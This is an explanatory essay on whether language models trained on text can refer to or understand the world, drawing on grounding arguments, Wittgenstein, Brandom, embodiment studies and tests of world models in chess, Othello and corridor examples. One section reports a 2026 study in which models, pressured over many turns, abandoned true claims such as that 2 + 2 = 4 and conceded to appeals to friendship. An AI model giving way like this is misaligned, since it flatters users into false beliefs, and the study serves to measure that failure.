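The oracle stands in for an unlimited supply of truthful text. For each expression, the learner queries the oracle a finite number of times and then produces a representation. It succeeds, or "emulates" the language, if a separate procedure without access to the oracle can use these representations to determine whether any two expressions have the same value in any context where both are valid.

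Whether a learner can emulate a language depends on whether the values of expressions change with context. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can validly occur, as in simple sums of whole numbers. They prove that a learner can emulate every such language. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and labels each expression with the position of the first string that is equal to it according to the oracle. For example, "2+6" and "5+3" are both labeled with the position of "8". Two expressions therefore get the same label exactly when their values are equal.

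Even then, nothing in the labels connects "8" with eight objects. Merrill and colleagues agree that a system without grounding cannot understand an expression if understanding means identifying the object it refers to. Their theorem concerns a weaker ability, which is preserving relations between meanings.

They also prove that emulation can be impossible when an expression's value varies with context, as the values of variables and pronouns do. Their counterexample is a family of languages of small programs. Each program contains a visible number $n$ and a symbol $M$. The value of $M$ is fixed within a language but unknown to the learner, and may be any whole number or infinity. The function `leq()` returns True if $n < M$. The learner has to work out for which values of $n$ `leq()` and `True` are equal.

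Suppose $M$ is infinite, so that the oracle always answers that they are equal. After asking about values of $n$ up to 1,000, the learner has the same answers it would have received if $M$ were 1,001. But at $n = 1{,}001$, `leq()` is true if $M$ is infinite and false if $M$ is 1,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite value of $M$ fits the same answers, so the learner's representations must fail for one of the two languages.

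The proof is sound, but the limit it establishes also applies to evidence other than text. Someone who ran these programs and watched what `leq()` printed would get the same information the oracle gives, and no finite amount of it could rule out an exception among untested cases. The definition of success also allows no errors. If $n$ has a known maximum, the learner can find $M$ by repeatedly halving the range in which it might lie, which takes about 20 questions for a million values of $n$.

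Merrill and colleagues say their proofs do not cover natural languages, though they expect these to be harder, partly because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text. Unlike their oracle's answers, real text also contains mistakes, lies and fiction.

### Causes and speech communities

Text is less cut off from the world than the octopus story suggests. People write about rain partly because it rains. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this gives a text-trained model an indirect causal link, through human writers, to the things people write about. People depend on such links too, since most know about quarks and ancient cities only from what others have said or written. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that the model differs in an important way because it depends on people for everything.

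Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby, because people often write about things that are absent, past or invented. This is a problem for any theory that treats words as detectors. It matters less if an original contact with a thing can fix what a word refers to from then on.

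According to Saul Kripke, someone first gives a thing a name, and other speakers pick up the name from people who already use it. Speakers can then refer to a person even if they know almost nothing about that person or have mostly false beliefs about them. Millière and Buckner describe how Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this view to language models. Human speakers can refer to something without knowing much about it or having met it, so the same lack does not show that a model's words fail to refer. The words can refer if the model counts as part of a speech community whose use of them goes back to the things themselves.

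Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name for the same thing as the people they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. A model may have no intentions, in which case it would not meet this requirement. Millière and Buckner report several answers to this objection. Koch argues that the model's design takes the place of an intention, because developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference.

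Lederman and Mahowald raise a case that is harder to explain by inherited reference. A model that draws a picture out of typed characters can invent a name for part of it, and the model cannot have inherited that name's reference from anyone. They suggest crediting models with intentions when that best explains the models' behaviour.

If mechanically repeating words is enough for them to refer to things, then a program that picks random sentences from an encyclopedia also produces sentences about platypuses. A model's words may therefore be about the world through inherited reference, but a tester also wants to know whether anything inside the model is about the world.

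Piantadosi and Hill explain meaning by a concept's relations to other concepts, not by reference. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although nobody can point to a clear example of either. Text contains much evidence about how concepts relate, so a model could learn these relations. Millière and Buckner reply that it is unclear whether statistical associations between words amount to the inferential relations the theory requires. The approach is also more convincing for "justice" than for a word like "coconut", which names something people can point to.

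### Training that selects for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying this information helped the system succeed.

The selection condition makes error possible. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog brain state that responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. If the state persists because it helped frogs respond to flies, it represents flies, and responding to a bee is a mistake.

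Training a model to predict the next token seems to be the wrong kind of history for making its words about things, because it rewards likely words whether or not they are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can provide the right kind. When developers reward a model for accurate answers, its success depends on facts about the world, and internal states that persist because they improve accuracy acquire the function of tracking those facts. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone may be enough in domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps a model predict the next move. They do not conclude that such a model has a mind or understands language.

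If raters reward whatever they believe or like, including fluent errors they have missed, training may give the model's states the function of tracking raters' opinions. In a comment below the article, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also tune until it works. A defender of the theory could accept that a controller represents temperature in this limited sense, since the theory makes no claim about understanding. But then a model that satisfies the theory may have representations no richer in kind than the controller's.

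### Whether matching structure is enough

Relations between points on a map match relations between places in a city. Philosophers call this a structural correspondence, and some think it helps determine what a representation is about. Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Several models of route planning suggest that rats use this correspondence to find short routes.

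Text-trained models contain such correspondences too. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that words for similar colours tended to produce similar internal activity in three language models. The match was modest but statistically significant.

A match alone proves little, because every structure matches many others. Suppose a model trained on walks along the five-room corridor has five internal states, one for each room. These states also match the floors of a five-storey building whose lift records R for up and L for down, so something other than the match must make them about rooms.

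Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. The system's processing must respond to the relations between its internal states. Slight colour differences between neurons, for example, would not qualify even if they happened to match something outside the brain, because nothing in the brain responds to them. The system's success must also depend on how closely its internal structure matches the external one. Patterns in a frog's brain could match the distances between asteroids by chance, but the match would not explain how the frog catches flies.

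Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence that models respond to internal relations. They isolated a vector (a list of numbers) that a model added to its internal activity when it moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed "China" produced "Beijing". In many other cases the vector only made the right capital more likely, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

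Deciding what counts as success is harder, because it depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but for a while most people keep writing "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict text. Williams uses the model's training history to decide which task it has. If the model has only learned to predict tokens, its task is to produce likely text. If raters have also rewarded it for accuracy, its task can be to give true answers.

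Even a model that only predicts text might use a representation of the real capitals to make its predictions, or it might rely on which city names usually appear near which country names. The real capitals and the word patterns mostly match, but "Australia" may appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Williams proposes adjusting the model's internal activity to match the real capitals more closely, separately adjusting it to match the word patterns more closely, and comparing how much each change improves performance.

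Chen and colleagues ran part of this experiment in 2023. They shifted the activity of two models away from the values a probe associated with a city's true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. Williams notes that Chen's team did not test the rival explanation from word patterns. They also marked answers against the true facts, although the models had been trained only to predict text. Structure that matches the world is therefore not enough for content, and for most real-world domains nobody has yet shown that language models use that structure in the way Williams requires.

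### Putnam's vat, cameras and tools

Putnam's argument that a lifelong brain in a vat cannot refer to trees seems to apply to a model that has only received text, except that the vat's machinery arose by chance and people who had seen trees wrote the model's text. In 1981 Putnam also discussed a case closer to a language model, a machine that can pass for a person in written conversation but cannot sense anything or act. He accepted that its designers gave it a causal link to apples, but thought the link too weak for reference because the machine would go on talking about apples in the same way if every apple disappeared. Harnad also considers indirect links insufficient, and says that language models are "cheating" with an enormous set of crib notes from people whose own words are grounded.

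A traveller who has not heard that a friend has died will also keep talking about the friend, and their words still refer to that friend. But the traveller will change what they say after hearing the news, and a model with fixed weights and no new input cannot. Putnam's point is therefore better evidence that such a model cannot keep up with changes in the world than that its words refer to nothing.

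The objection no longer applies to a system that can use a camera or search the web, because its answers can change when the apples are gone. Bender and Koller's premise also stops applying once training pairs words with images or with the results of actions. Merrill and colleagues leave open what a learner could do with such extra information, though any finite amount of it could still miss a distant exception. Searle's argument, if it was right to begin with, still applies because a camera only supplies more symbols. Harnad requires more than images. He requires a robot with human-like abilities to sense and act that learns categories by trying things and being corrected.

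Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to be about things. A model that receives pixels may represent only patterns of pixels. A language model attached to a robot gains no new reference if a separate component controls the movements and the model never learns from the results. They find recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links images and language to actions and their success, more interesting. When a language model uses an external memory and runs code, the content may belong to the model or to the whole system, so a tester has to specify which one the test is about.

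### What outputs leave undecided

Outputs can be good evidence of matching structure and reliable use. A tester can ask for directions between many pairs of cities, check whether the answers fit on one map, and then set tasks that require the map, such as planning a route around a closed border. Questions whose correct answers differ from common word pairings are especially useful. A system that names Canberra as Australia's capital is not simply choosing the city that people mention most often with Australia, although it may be repeating a sentence from its training data.

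When two domains have the same structure, outputs cannot show which one the system's states are about. A model trained on records from the corridor and one trained on records from the lift can give identical predictions for every string of Ls and Rs. Williams's experiment cannot distinguish the corridor from the lift either, because it only works when the two structures differ. So the tester has to ask the developers where the records came from and what the training rewarded.

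That history also affects what each model can learn later. If builders add a sixth room to the corridor and the developers retrain both models on new records from their original sources, only the model that learns from the corridor can learn about the new room.

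## Deciding whether understanding requires a body or a shared practice

Several twentieth-century philosophers held that understanding consists in dealing well with things and with other people directly, without first forming an inner picture and working out what lies behind it. They rejected the assumption, common in the debate over grounding, that understanding is something inside a system that has to be connected to the world outside. If they are right, a tester cannot establish understanding by looking for an inner model, and a system that has never handled anything or answered to anyone may lack understanding however good its predictions are.

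### Skilled coping

In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger described a carpenter using a hammer. While the work goes well, the carpenter thinks about the job and hardly notices the hammer. The carpenter looks at it as an object with a shape and a weight only when its head comes loose. Heidegger took absorbed use to be the basic way people relate to things, and detached observation to be a special case. Immanuel Kant had called it a scandal that philosophy had no proof of an external world, and Heidegger replied that the scandal was that philosophers kept expecting one.

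Hubert Dreyfus used these ideas to criticize artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an experienced driver responds to the road and the sound of the engine without consulting rules. Dreyfus called this ability skilled coping. AI programs then relied on hand-written facts and rules, and he argued that no list of them could be enough, because applying a rule requires a sense of what matters in the situation.

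Learned systems do not depend on such lists, but Dreyfus extended the criticism to them. Fenoglio (2026) recounts in *Asymmetric Communication* that Dreyfus thought neural networks also left out a person's involvement in a situation. He expected a network to generalise from examples as people do only if it shared human needs and had something like a human body. This is a prediction about outputs, so a tester can check it.

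Dreyfus and Charles Taylor later argued in *Retrieving Realism* (2015) that skilled coping dissolves scepticism. They blame scepticism on the idea that people know the world only through something inside them, such as ideas or brain states, which may not match what is outside. They argue that the ability to walk along a rough path exists only in actually walking on it, not as a picture of the path. People do make mistakes about particular things, but in their view people discover these mistakes by dealing with other things, so it makes no sense to doubt everything at once.

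This explains why scepticism seems idle in daily life, but it doesn't clearly defeat the brain-in-a-vat argument. A computer that can supply the experience of seeing hands can also supply that of stumbling on a path and recovering. Dreyfus and Taylor could reply that someone in a lifelong simulation really does cope with a simulated path, but that brings them close to Chalmers's position. Their account is more useful as advice about testing. If a cup slides as a robot reaches for it and the robot adjusts its grip, the adjustment is evidence of an ability that the robot would not demonstrate by reporting the cup's position.

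### Intelligence without representation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that robots could behave intelligently without any central model of their surroundings, by responding directly to what they sensed. His robots had layers of simple behaviours that linked sensors to movement, such as one layer for avoiding obstacles and another for wandering. One robot, Herbert, roamed the offices of his laboratory collecting drink cans without a map of the building.

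In the five-room corridor, a robot that has to reach room 5 needs only the rule "move right until you hit a wall". It still arrives if someone pushes it back two rooms, so recovering from a push doesn't show that a system models its surroundings. But suppose the robot has to stop in room 3 and can see only which doors are open. Room 3 looks just like its neighbours, so the robot must keep track of something it can't currently see, such as the number of moves since it last touched a wall. Brooks's claim holds for goals a robot can reach using only its present sensations, but it fails for many others. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives a precise version of a related reply for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

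### Knowing how

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing how from knowing that. Someone can know all the rules of chess and a great deal of advice about strategy and still play badly. Ryle argued that people must sometimes act intelligently without first consulting a rule, although many philosophers had assumed otherwise. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly, since they can pick the wrong rule for the occasion. If doing it well always required consulting another rule, the process would never end.

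Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that fits the finding that language models could define concepts correctly and then fail to use them. It also explains why it is unfair to require a robot that handles cups well to state the principles it relies on, since most people couldn't state them either.

Ryle argues that a single success does not establish skill, because a shot that hits the bull's-eye may be luck. To tell whether it was, an onlooker would consider the shooter's other shots, past record, explanations and advice to others, looking for a disposition to shoot well in varied conditions.

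### Language games and rules

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a builder and an assistant whose language has four words. When the builder calls "slab!", the assistant brings one. To understand the word is to play one's part in this activity. Wittgenstein called such activities language games and included describing, joking and giving orders among them.

Wittgenstein thought that following a rule also depends on a shared activity. Saul Kripke illustrated this with a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Their past answers fit addition, but they also fit a strange rule that gives the same results as addition for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else. When the person calculates 68 + 57, nothing in those answers determines whether 125 or 5 continues the rule they were following. Kripke argued that nothing in the person's mind determines it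 either, and that calling 125 correct makes sense because other people would accept it and object to 5.

The first half of this argument applies to every test, since a finite set of answers always fits more than one rule. The second half is more doubtful, because a whole community can get a sum wrong. Fenoglio nevertheless relies on the second half to argue that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition. On this account, following the rule would require the machine to take part in a practice where others can challenge it, correct it and ask it to justify itself.

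*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) compares a person's answer with a chatbot's. Alice asks what country is south of Rwanda, and both her friend Bob and the chatbot say Burundi. Bob knows that a person is asking. He can look at a map, consult someone else or argue the point, and can change his mind as a result. The language model inside the chatbot only predicts words. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" probably follows certain words is different from knowing where Burundi is. A model can also predict that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but this doesn't amount to knowing a fact about the world.

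Shanahan recognises that the argument is weaker against the complete chatbot than against the bare model. He says a complete system could in principle have beliefs, but a simple question-answering program cannot take full part in the "human language game of truth". Such a program doesn't share our world, so it cannot use evidence from that world to update what it says.

Some readers took this to mean that language models merely predict words and could never have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading and says he was asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". He suggests that the word is originally used in situations where, for example, someone asks whether a pot is full of water, and another person walks over, looks inside and reports back. A chatbot that only exchanges text cannot do this. As developers add images, web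 searches, the ability to run code and eventually a body, we can use the word with fewer caveats.

A tester can stage the scene with the pot by arranging a fact that the system cannot know in advance, giving it a way to find out, and checking whether its answers and actions change accordingly. Many assistants can already do this with files and web pages, and language models that control robots can try it with a real pot.

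Robert Brandom's inferentialism gives a more detailed account of what participation involves. Someone who says that the pot is full is also committed to other claims, such as that it is not empty and that tipping it will spill water. Listeners can ask for reasons, and they keep track of which claims the speaker is committed to and entitled to, a practice Brandom calls scorekeeping. On his view, a sentence gets both its meaning and its ability to represent the world from its role in this exchange of reasons.

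Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think that Brandom's inferentialism suits language models because it does not begin with a speaker's inner intentions or with a link between words and objects. They treat the human rankings used in post-training as a source of norms, and propose that truth for a language model is a kind of consensus. They acknowledge tensions between the theory and the numerical way models process text. The appeal to consensus is a serious weakness for verification, because a fluent error that every rater missed would count as true.

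Fenoglio also starts from Brandom but reaches the opposite conclusion. Fenoglio argues that people judge whether a model's output is correct, people bear responsibility for acting on it, and the output has no standing until someone takes it up. The model produces possible claims but does not track what speakers are committed or entitled to. Greater capability would not change this, Fenoglio says, because what matters is the system's position in a practice, which no behaviour can establish. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

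This account explains well who should answer for a model's mistakes, but it is less convincing about what the model knows. A satellite navigation device has no standing in any practice, yet it can be right or wrong about where the car is, and a tester can count its errors. Models can also withdraw a claim when told it conflicts with an earlier one. Fenoglio would treat this as mere behaviour, but it is much of what an outside observer of scorekeeping would see.

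### Certainties that practice takes for granted

Wittgenstein's last notes, published as *On Certainty* (1969), discuss Moore's claim to know that he had hands. Wittgenstein agreed that Moore could not sensibly doubt this in ordinary circumstances, but denied that evidence supported it, because nothing Moore could offer as evidence was more certain than his having hands. If he doubted that, he would have no better reason to trust the eyes he checked with. Wittgenstein compared such certainties to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn. People show them mainly in what they do, for example by reaching for a cup without first checking that they have a hand.

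This suggests, against the sceptic, that doubting anything requires taking something else for granted, though it does not prove that what people take for granted is true. It also suggests testing whether a system has such assumptions, or hinges, by checking whether it holds on to them even when it loses an argument about them.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried this on 16 models. They presented a false claim in each of five domains, waited for the model to reject it, and then applied pressure for up to 20 turns. They appealed to friendship, questioned whether the model knew anything, exploited its earlier concessions and criticised its way of arguing, but offered no evidence for the false claim.

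| Domain | False claim | How some of the earlier models gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Science | The Earth is flat | They conceded that they could not check their scientific sources |
| History | The Moon landing was fake | GPT-4o conceded that it lacked real knowledge, then called accepting the claim "reasonable" |
| Geography | Barcelona is the capital of Spain | They agreed that friends should trust each other |
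| Biology | Evolution is false | They agreed that partners need shared beliefs |
| Mathematics | 2 + 2 = 5 | They applied earlier concessions about certainty to arithmetic |

All eight models in the first group, which were available by October 2025, gave in, usually within three to eight turns. The second group consisted of eight successors available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some of these resisted the appeals to friendship by stalling or refusing, but they too eventually gave in, typically after conceding that their confidence only reflected their training data. Some of the models were already old when Sokol and colleagues tested them (OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, for example), and even the second group is no longer current.

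The results show that these models' stated certainties could be moved, but the criterion for failure was strict. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so even once. If a model had a 20% chance of giving way in each run, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

Openly suspending judgment also counted as abandoning a claim, so a student who finished Descartes's first *Meditation* and said they no longer knew whether the Earth was round would have failed too. Sokol and colleagues point out that they did not test people with the same conversations. They also did not compare the five claims with minor facts. That comparison matters because a hinge is supposed to be harder to give up than other beliefs, and a model could eventually abandon "2 + 2 = 4" but abandon a claim about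 a small town's population much sooner.

What a model says can also differ from what it relies on. After accepting that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described ships fading into haze instead of dropping below the horizon. Accepting the claim therefore changed what it wrote later, but a storyteller playing along would write the same thing. A better test would give the model a practical task in the same conversation. If a model has just agreed that 2 + 2 = 5 but still adds up a restaurant bill correctly, arithmetic remains a hinge for it in Wittgenstein's sense.

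### Comparing ratings of what words feel like

If meaning depends on the body, a system without one should do worst on the parts of meaning that involve sensing and moving. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with about 4,442 words and 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions, such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to imagine, did not concern particular senses or movements. Six concerned the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concerned actions with parts of the body. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants.

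The team tested two models trained only on text, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini. The models received almost the same instructions as the human raters. When the team asked the models how much they experienced something through a sense or a movement, they answered that they had no body, so the team asked how much humans experience it instead.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports correlations between the models' ratings and the average human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings put the words in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

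| Dimension | GPT-3.5, text only | GPT-4, text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Action with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that the model did worse in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor dimensions. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

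Training on images seemed to help most on the dimensions most closely related to sight. The strength of that relation explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But the models in each pair differed in other ways, and their makers disclosed little about their training, so images may not be the cause. Most of these data also come from models available in 2023.

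A later experiment complicates the embodied explanation. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) began with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images. Its ratings of how strongly people experience words through sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, so training on images had not been enough to make the two agree. The team then trained the model further on human ratings, without giving it a body or new senses.

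To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues checked whether words close together in the human ratings were also close together in the model's. The correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.577, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also improved the model's ratings of movement. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less, which suggests that part of the original gap came from the model's difficulty with the rating task.

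The human ratings came from people with bodies, so a defender of embodiment can fairly say that the model's information came from their experience. This also means that we cannot conclude from a high score on a rating test that a system has experienced anything, or from a low score that it needs a body.

Newer models do well only when someone names the dimension for them. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models to list whatever properties or situations came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. Models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and internal states. The paper also tested whether models and people used each category for the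 same words. The best model's average correlation with people was only about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models did not reliably do better.

A score of 0.97 is a demanding standard because it comes from comparing group averages, and a single person would probably score lower. But when Chlapanis and colleagues directly asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, the best came within about 0.1 of the human level, and larger models did better. The models therefore have much of the relevant information but do not use it as people do, a difference that a tester who only asks for ratings would miss.

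### Lives with fewer senses or less movement

People born blind are the most familiar counterexample to the view that each concept requires the matching sense. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people with little or no sight from birth represented colours much as sighted people do. Part of what they know seems to come from language, and some may come through other senses, as shape does through touch.

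The sociologist Harry Collins used a more extreme case against Dreyfus, that of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was born blind and with cerebral palsy, and had hardly used her hands. Other people had read to her all her life, and she was well informed and spoke fluently. Collins concluded that she had learned about the world by taking part in a community's conversation, with very little bodily skill. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body with a front and a back, which other people moved through the world, and that she had human feelings and needs.

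Dreyfus's reply is reasonable, but it weakens his position considerably. If so little bodily activity is enough, then skilled handling of objects cannot be necessary for understanding talk about them. He can still claim that some body is necessary, but no human life can test that, because everyone has one. Madeleine's case fits a practice-based account better, since people had talked with her and answered her throughout her life. A language model learns first from a record of other people's conversations, and it needs far more language than any person hears. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the text used to train GPT-3 would take a person 20,000 years to read. A body may therefore make it much faster to learn some things without being necessary for learning them.

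*Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science of the Mind* (Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2024) defends a version of embodiment that doesn't require contact with a real world. It requires an agent to have sensory and motor representations, treat them as coming from outside itself, and try to explain them with a model of what is there. A brain in a vat could do this, but Oved and colleagues say language models don't, even those that accept images, because they don't treat their inputs as caused by anything outside themselves.

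Whether a system treats its input as having an outside cause is easier to test than whether it has a body. If a camera image shows a cup with a strange dark patch, a tester can see whether the system identifies a shadow, a stain and a dirty lens as possible causes, and whether it moves the camera or wipes the lens to find out which is right. A system that does this reliably is meeting the condition, at least in its behaviour. The claim that all language models fail it therefore needs checking for each system.

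### Success as a criterion or as evidence

Ryle held that knowing how to do something consists in being able to do it well across varied circumstances. Others think that success is only evidence of knowledge. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that to know how to do something is to know, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. A pianist who loses both arms still seems to know how to play. Likewise, a language model with no hands might know how to tie a knot. Ryle could reply that the pianist can still teach and notice a student's mistakes, which also exercises the skill. On either view, a tester who sees a system fail at one kind of output should try another before concluding that the knowledge is missing.

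A system can also succeed without understanding. The robot that moves right until it hits a wall reaches room 5 every time, but few people would say that it understands corridors. A defender of Ryle can answer that it would fail if asked to stop in room 3, so it lacks the broader ability that understanding requires. But that ability covers an unlimited range of situations, and a test samples only some of them. A good result is therefore only evidence of understanding, even on the view that understanding consists in success.

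The views differ over a system that would succeed at a task in every relevant situation, but by an internal method that seems nothing like understanding. Ryle's account implies that this system knows how to do the task. Searle would deny that it understands anything, and Fenoglio would say that it still has no standing in a human practice. More outputs could not settle the disagreement, because all three could already agree on everything the system would do.

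## Testing whether the system treats the same situation the same way

The rules of a board game or the layout of a street map determine which moves are possible in each situation, so a tester can check a system's outputs against the truth without first deciding whether understanding needs a body or a community. If two sequences of moves lead to the same situation, the same next moves are possible after both, and a system that keeps track of the situation should predict the same possible moves in each case.

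### Checking the next move

The simplest check is the next-move test, in which the tester gives the system the beginning of a game and sees whether the move it ranks as most likely is legal. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on 200,000 chess games. Their notation gives only the starting and ending squares of each move, so f1b5 means that the piece on f1 moves to b5. After a few opening moves, the tester can add "f1" and see which square the model predicts next. If a white bishop is on f1 and the model predicts g1, it has probably failed to track which piece is on f1, because bishops move diagonally. If it predicts g2, where White still has a pawn, it has probably failed to track the pawn.

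Toshniwal and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 positions from games outside the training data, 51 to 100 moves in. Its first choice of square was legal 97.7% of the time. When they checked as many of its top choices as the piece had legal squares, such as the top five for a piece with five, an average of only 85.6% were legal. They expected this drop because people who play chess make sensible moves and leave many legal ones unplayed.

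In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) moved the test to Othello, where players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. They trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games and another on roughly 110,000 championship games. The first version's top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorised games, they trained a further model on data that excluded all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

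The same study was the first to probe Othello-GPT. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares, but a slightly more complex probe misclassified as few as 1.7%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that linear probes also work well if they classify each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the output test to several larger language models and required two legal moves in a row.

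A high score on the next-move test can be almost no evidence that a system has learned about the world. In the five-room corridor, a program can score 100% by predicting R first and then always predicting the opposite of the last move. Every prediction is legal because the walker can always step back into the room they just left. The program only has to store one letter, the last move.

Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give a larger example, which they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A guesser who gives each column a probability of one seventh knows nothing about the board. But with 1,000 rows, a column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, so the share of boards without a full column is

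$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

On all of these boards, any guess is legal. The guesser therefore names a valid column in more than 99% of states.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that if a system gives some probability to every legal next move and none to any illegal one, after every possible history, then it is right about all longer continuations too. This supports the test, but a nearly perfect score does not imply a nearly perfect model. The guesser's few errors all occur on boards with a full column, the only boards where the state affects which next moves are legal.

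### Telling states apart by what can follow

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that longer sequences solve this problem in any world with finitely many states. If a description of the world has no redundant states, then for any two states, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not the other. For example, rooms 2 and 3 of the corridor both allow L and R as the next move, but only room 3 allows LL, which ends in room 1. From room 2, the second L runs into the wall.

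The separating sequence can be very long. Two Connect-4 boards with 1,000 rows might differ only in the first column, which holds three discs on one and four on the other. Only a sequence that puts 997 more discs into that column can separate them.

Vafa and colleagues call the set of shortest separating sequences the Myhill-Nerode boundary. A sequence belongs to the boundary between states $q_1$ and $q_2$ if $q_1$ allows it, $q_2$ does not, and both allow every move before the last. With room 3 as $q_1$ and room 2 as $q_2$, the boundary sequences of at most five moves are LL, LRLL and RLLL. LLR is not in the boundary because LL has already separated the rooms. RRR separates them in the other direction, because room 2 allows it and room 3 does not.

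### The compression and distinction tests

To apply this idea to a sequence model, the tester has to decide which continuations the model accepts. Such models almost never give a move a probability of exactly zero, so Vafa and colleagues set an acceptance threshold, usually 0.01. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every move a probability above the threshold.

The compression test checks whether the model treats two routes to the same state alike:

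1. Pick a state at random and find two different histories that lead to it.
2. Let the model generate continuations after the first history, using only moves above the threshold. The Manhattan study used 30.
3. Feed the same continuations to the model after the second history.
4. Fail the pair if any move in any continuation now falls below the threshold.

The score is the average share of pairs that pass. It can only overstate the model's consistency, because a pair that passes with 30 continuations might fail if more were tested.

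The distinction test starts from two different states, with one history for each. The tester works out the true boundary up to some length and estimates the model's own boundary by sampling. Let $A(q)$ be the set of continuations that state $q$ allows and $\hat{A}(s)$ the set that the model accepts after history $s$. If $B$ is the true boundary and $\hat{B}$ the model's, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (\hat{A}(s_1) \setminus \hat{A}(s_2))|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{B} \cap (A(q_1) \setminus A(q_2))|}{|\hat{B}|}.$$

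Here $\setminus$ means "but not in". Recall is the share of real differences that the model finds, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

Suppose a corridor model is given RR, which ends in room 3, and R, which ends in room 2. It correctly accepts LL only after RR, but it accepts LRLL and RLLL after both, although these are also valid only after RR. The model captures one of the three real differences, so its recall is 1/3. It also accepts RRL after RR but rejects it after R, although both rooms allow it. Only one of the two distinctions it makes is real, so its precision is 1/2.

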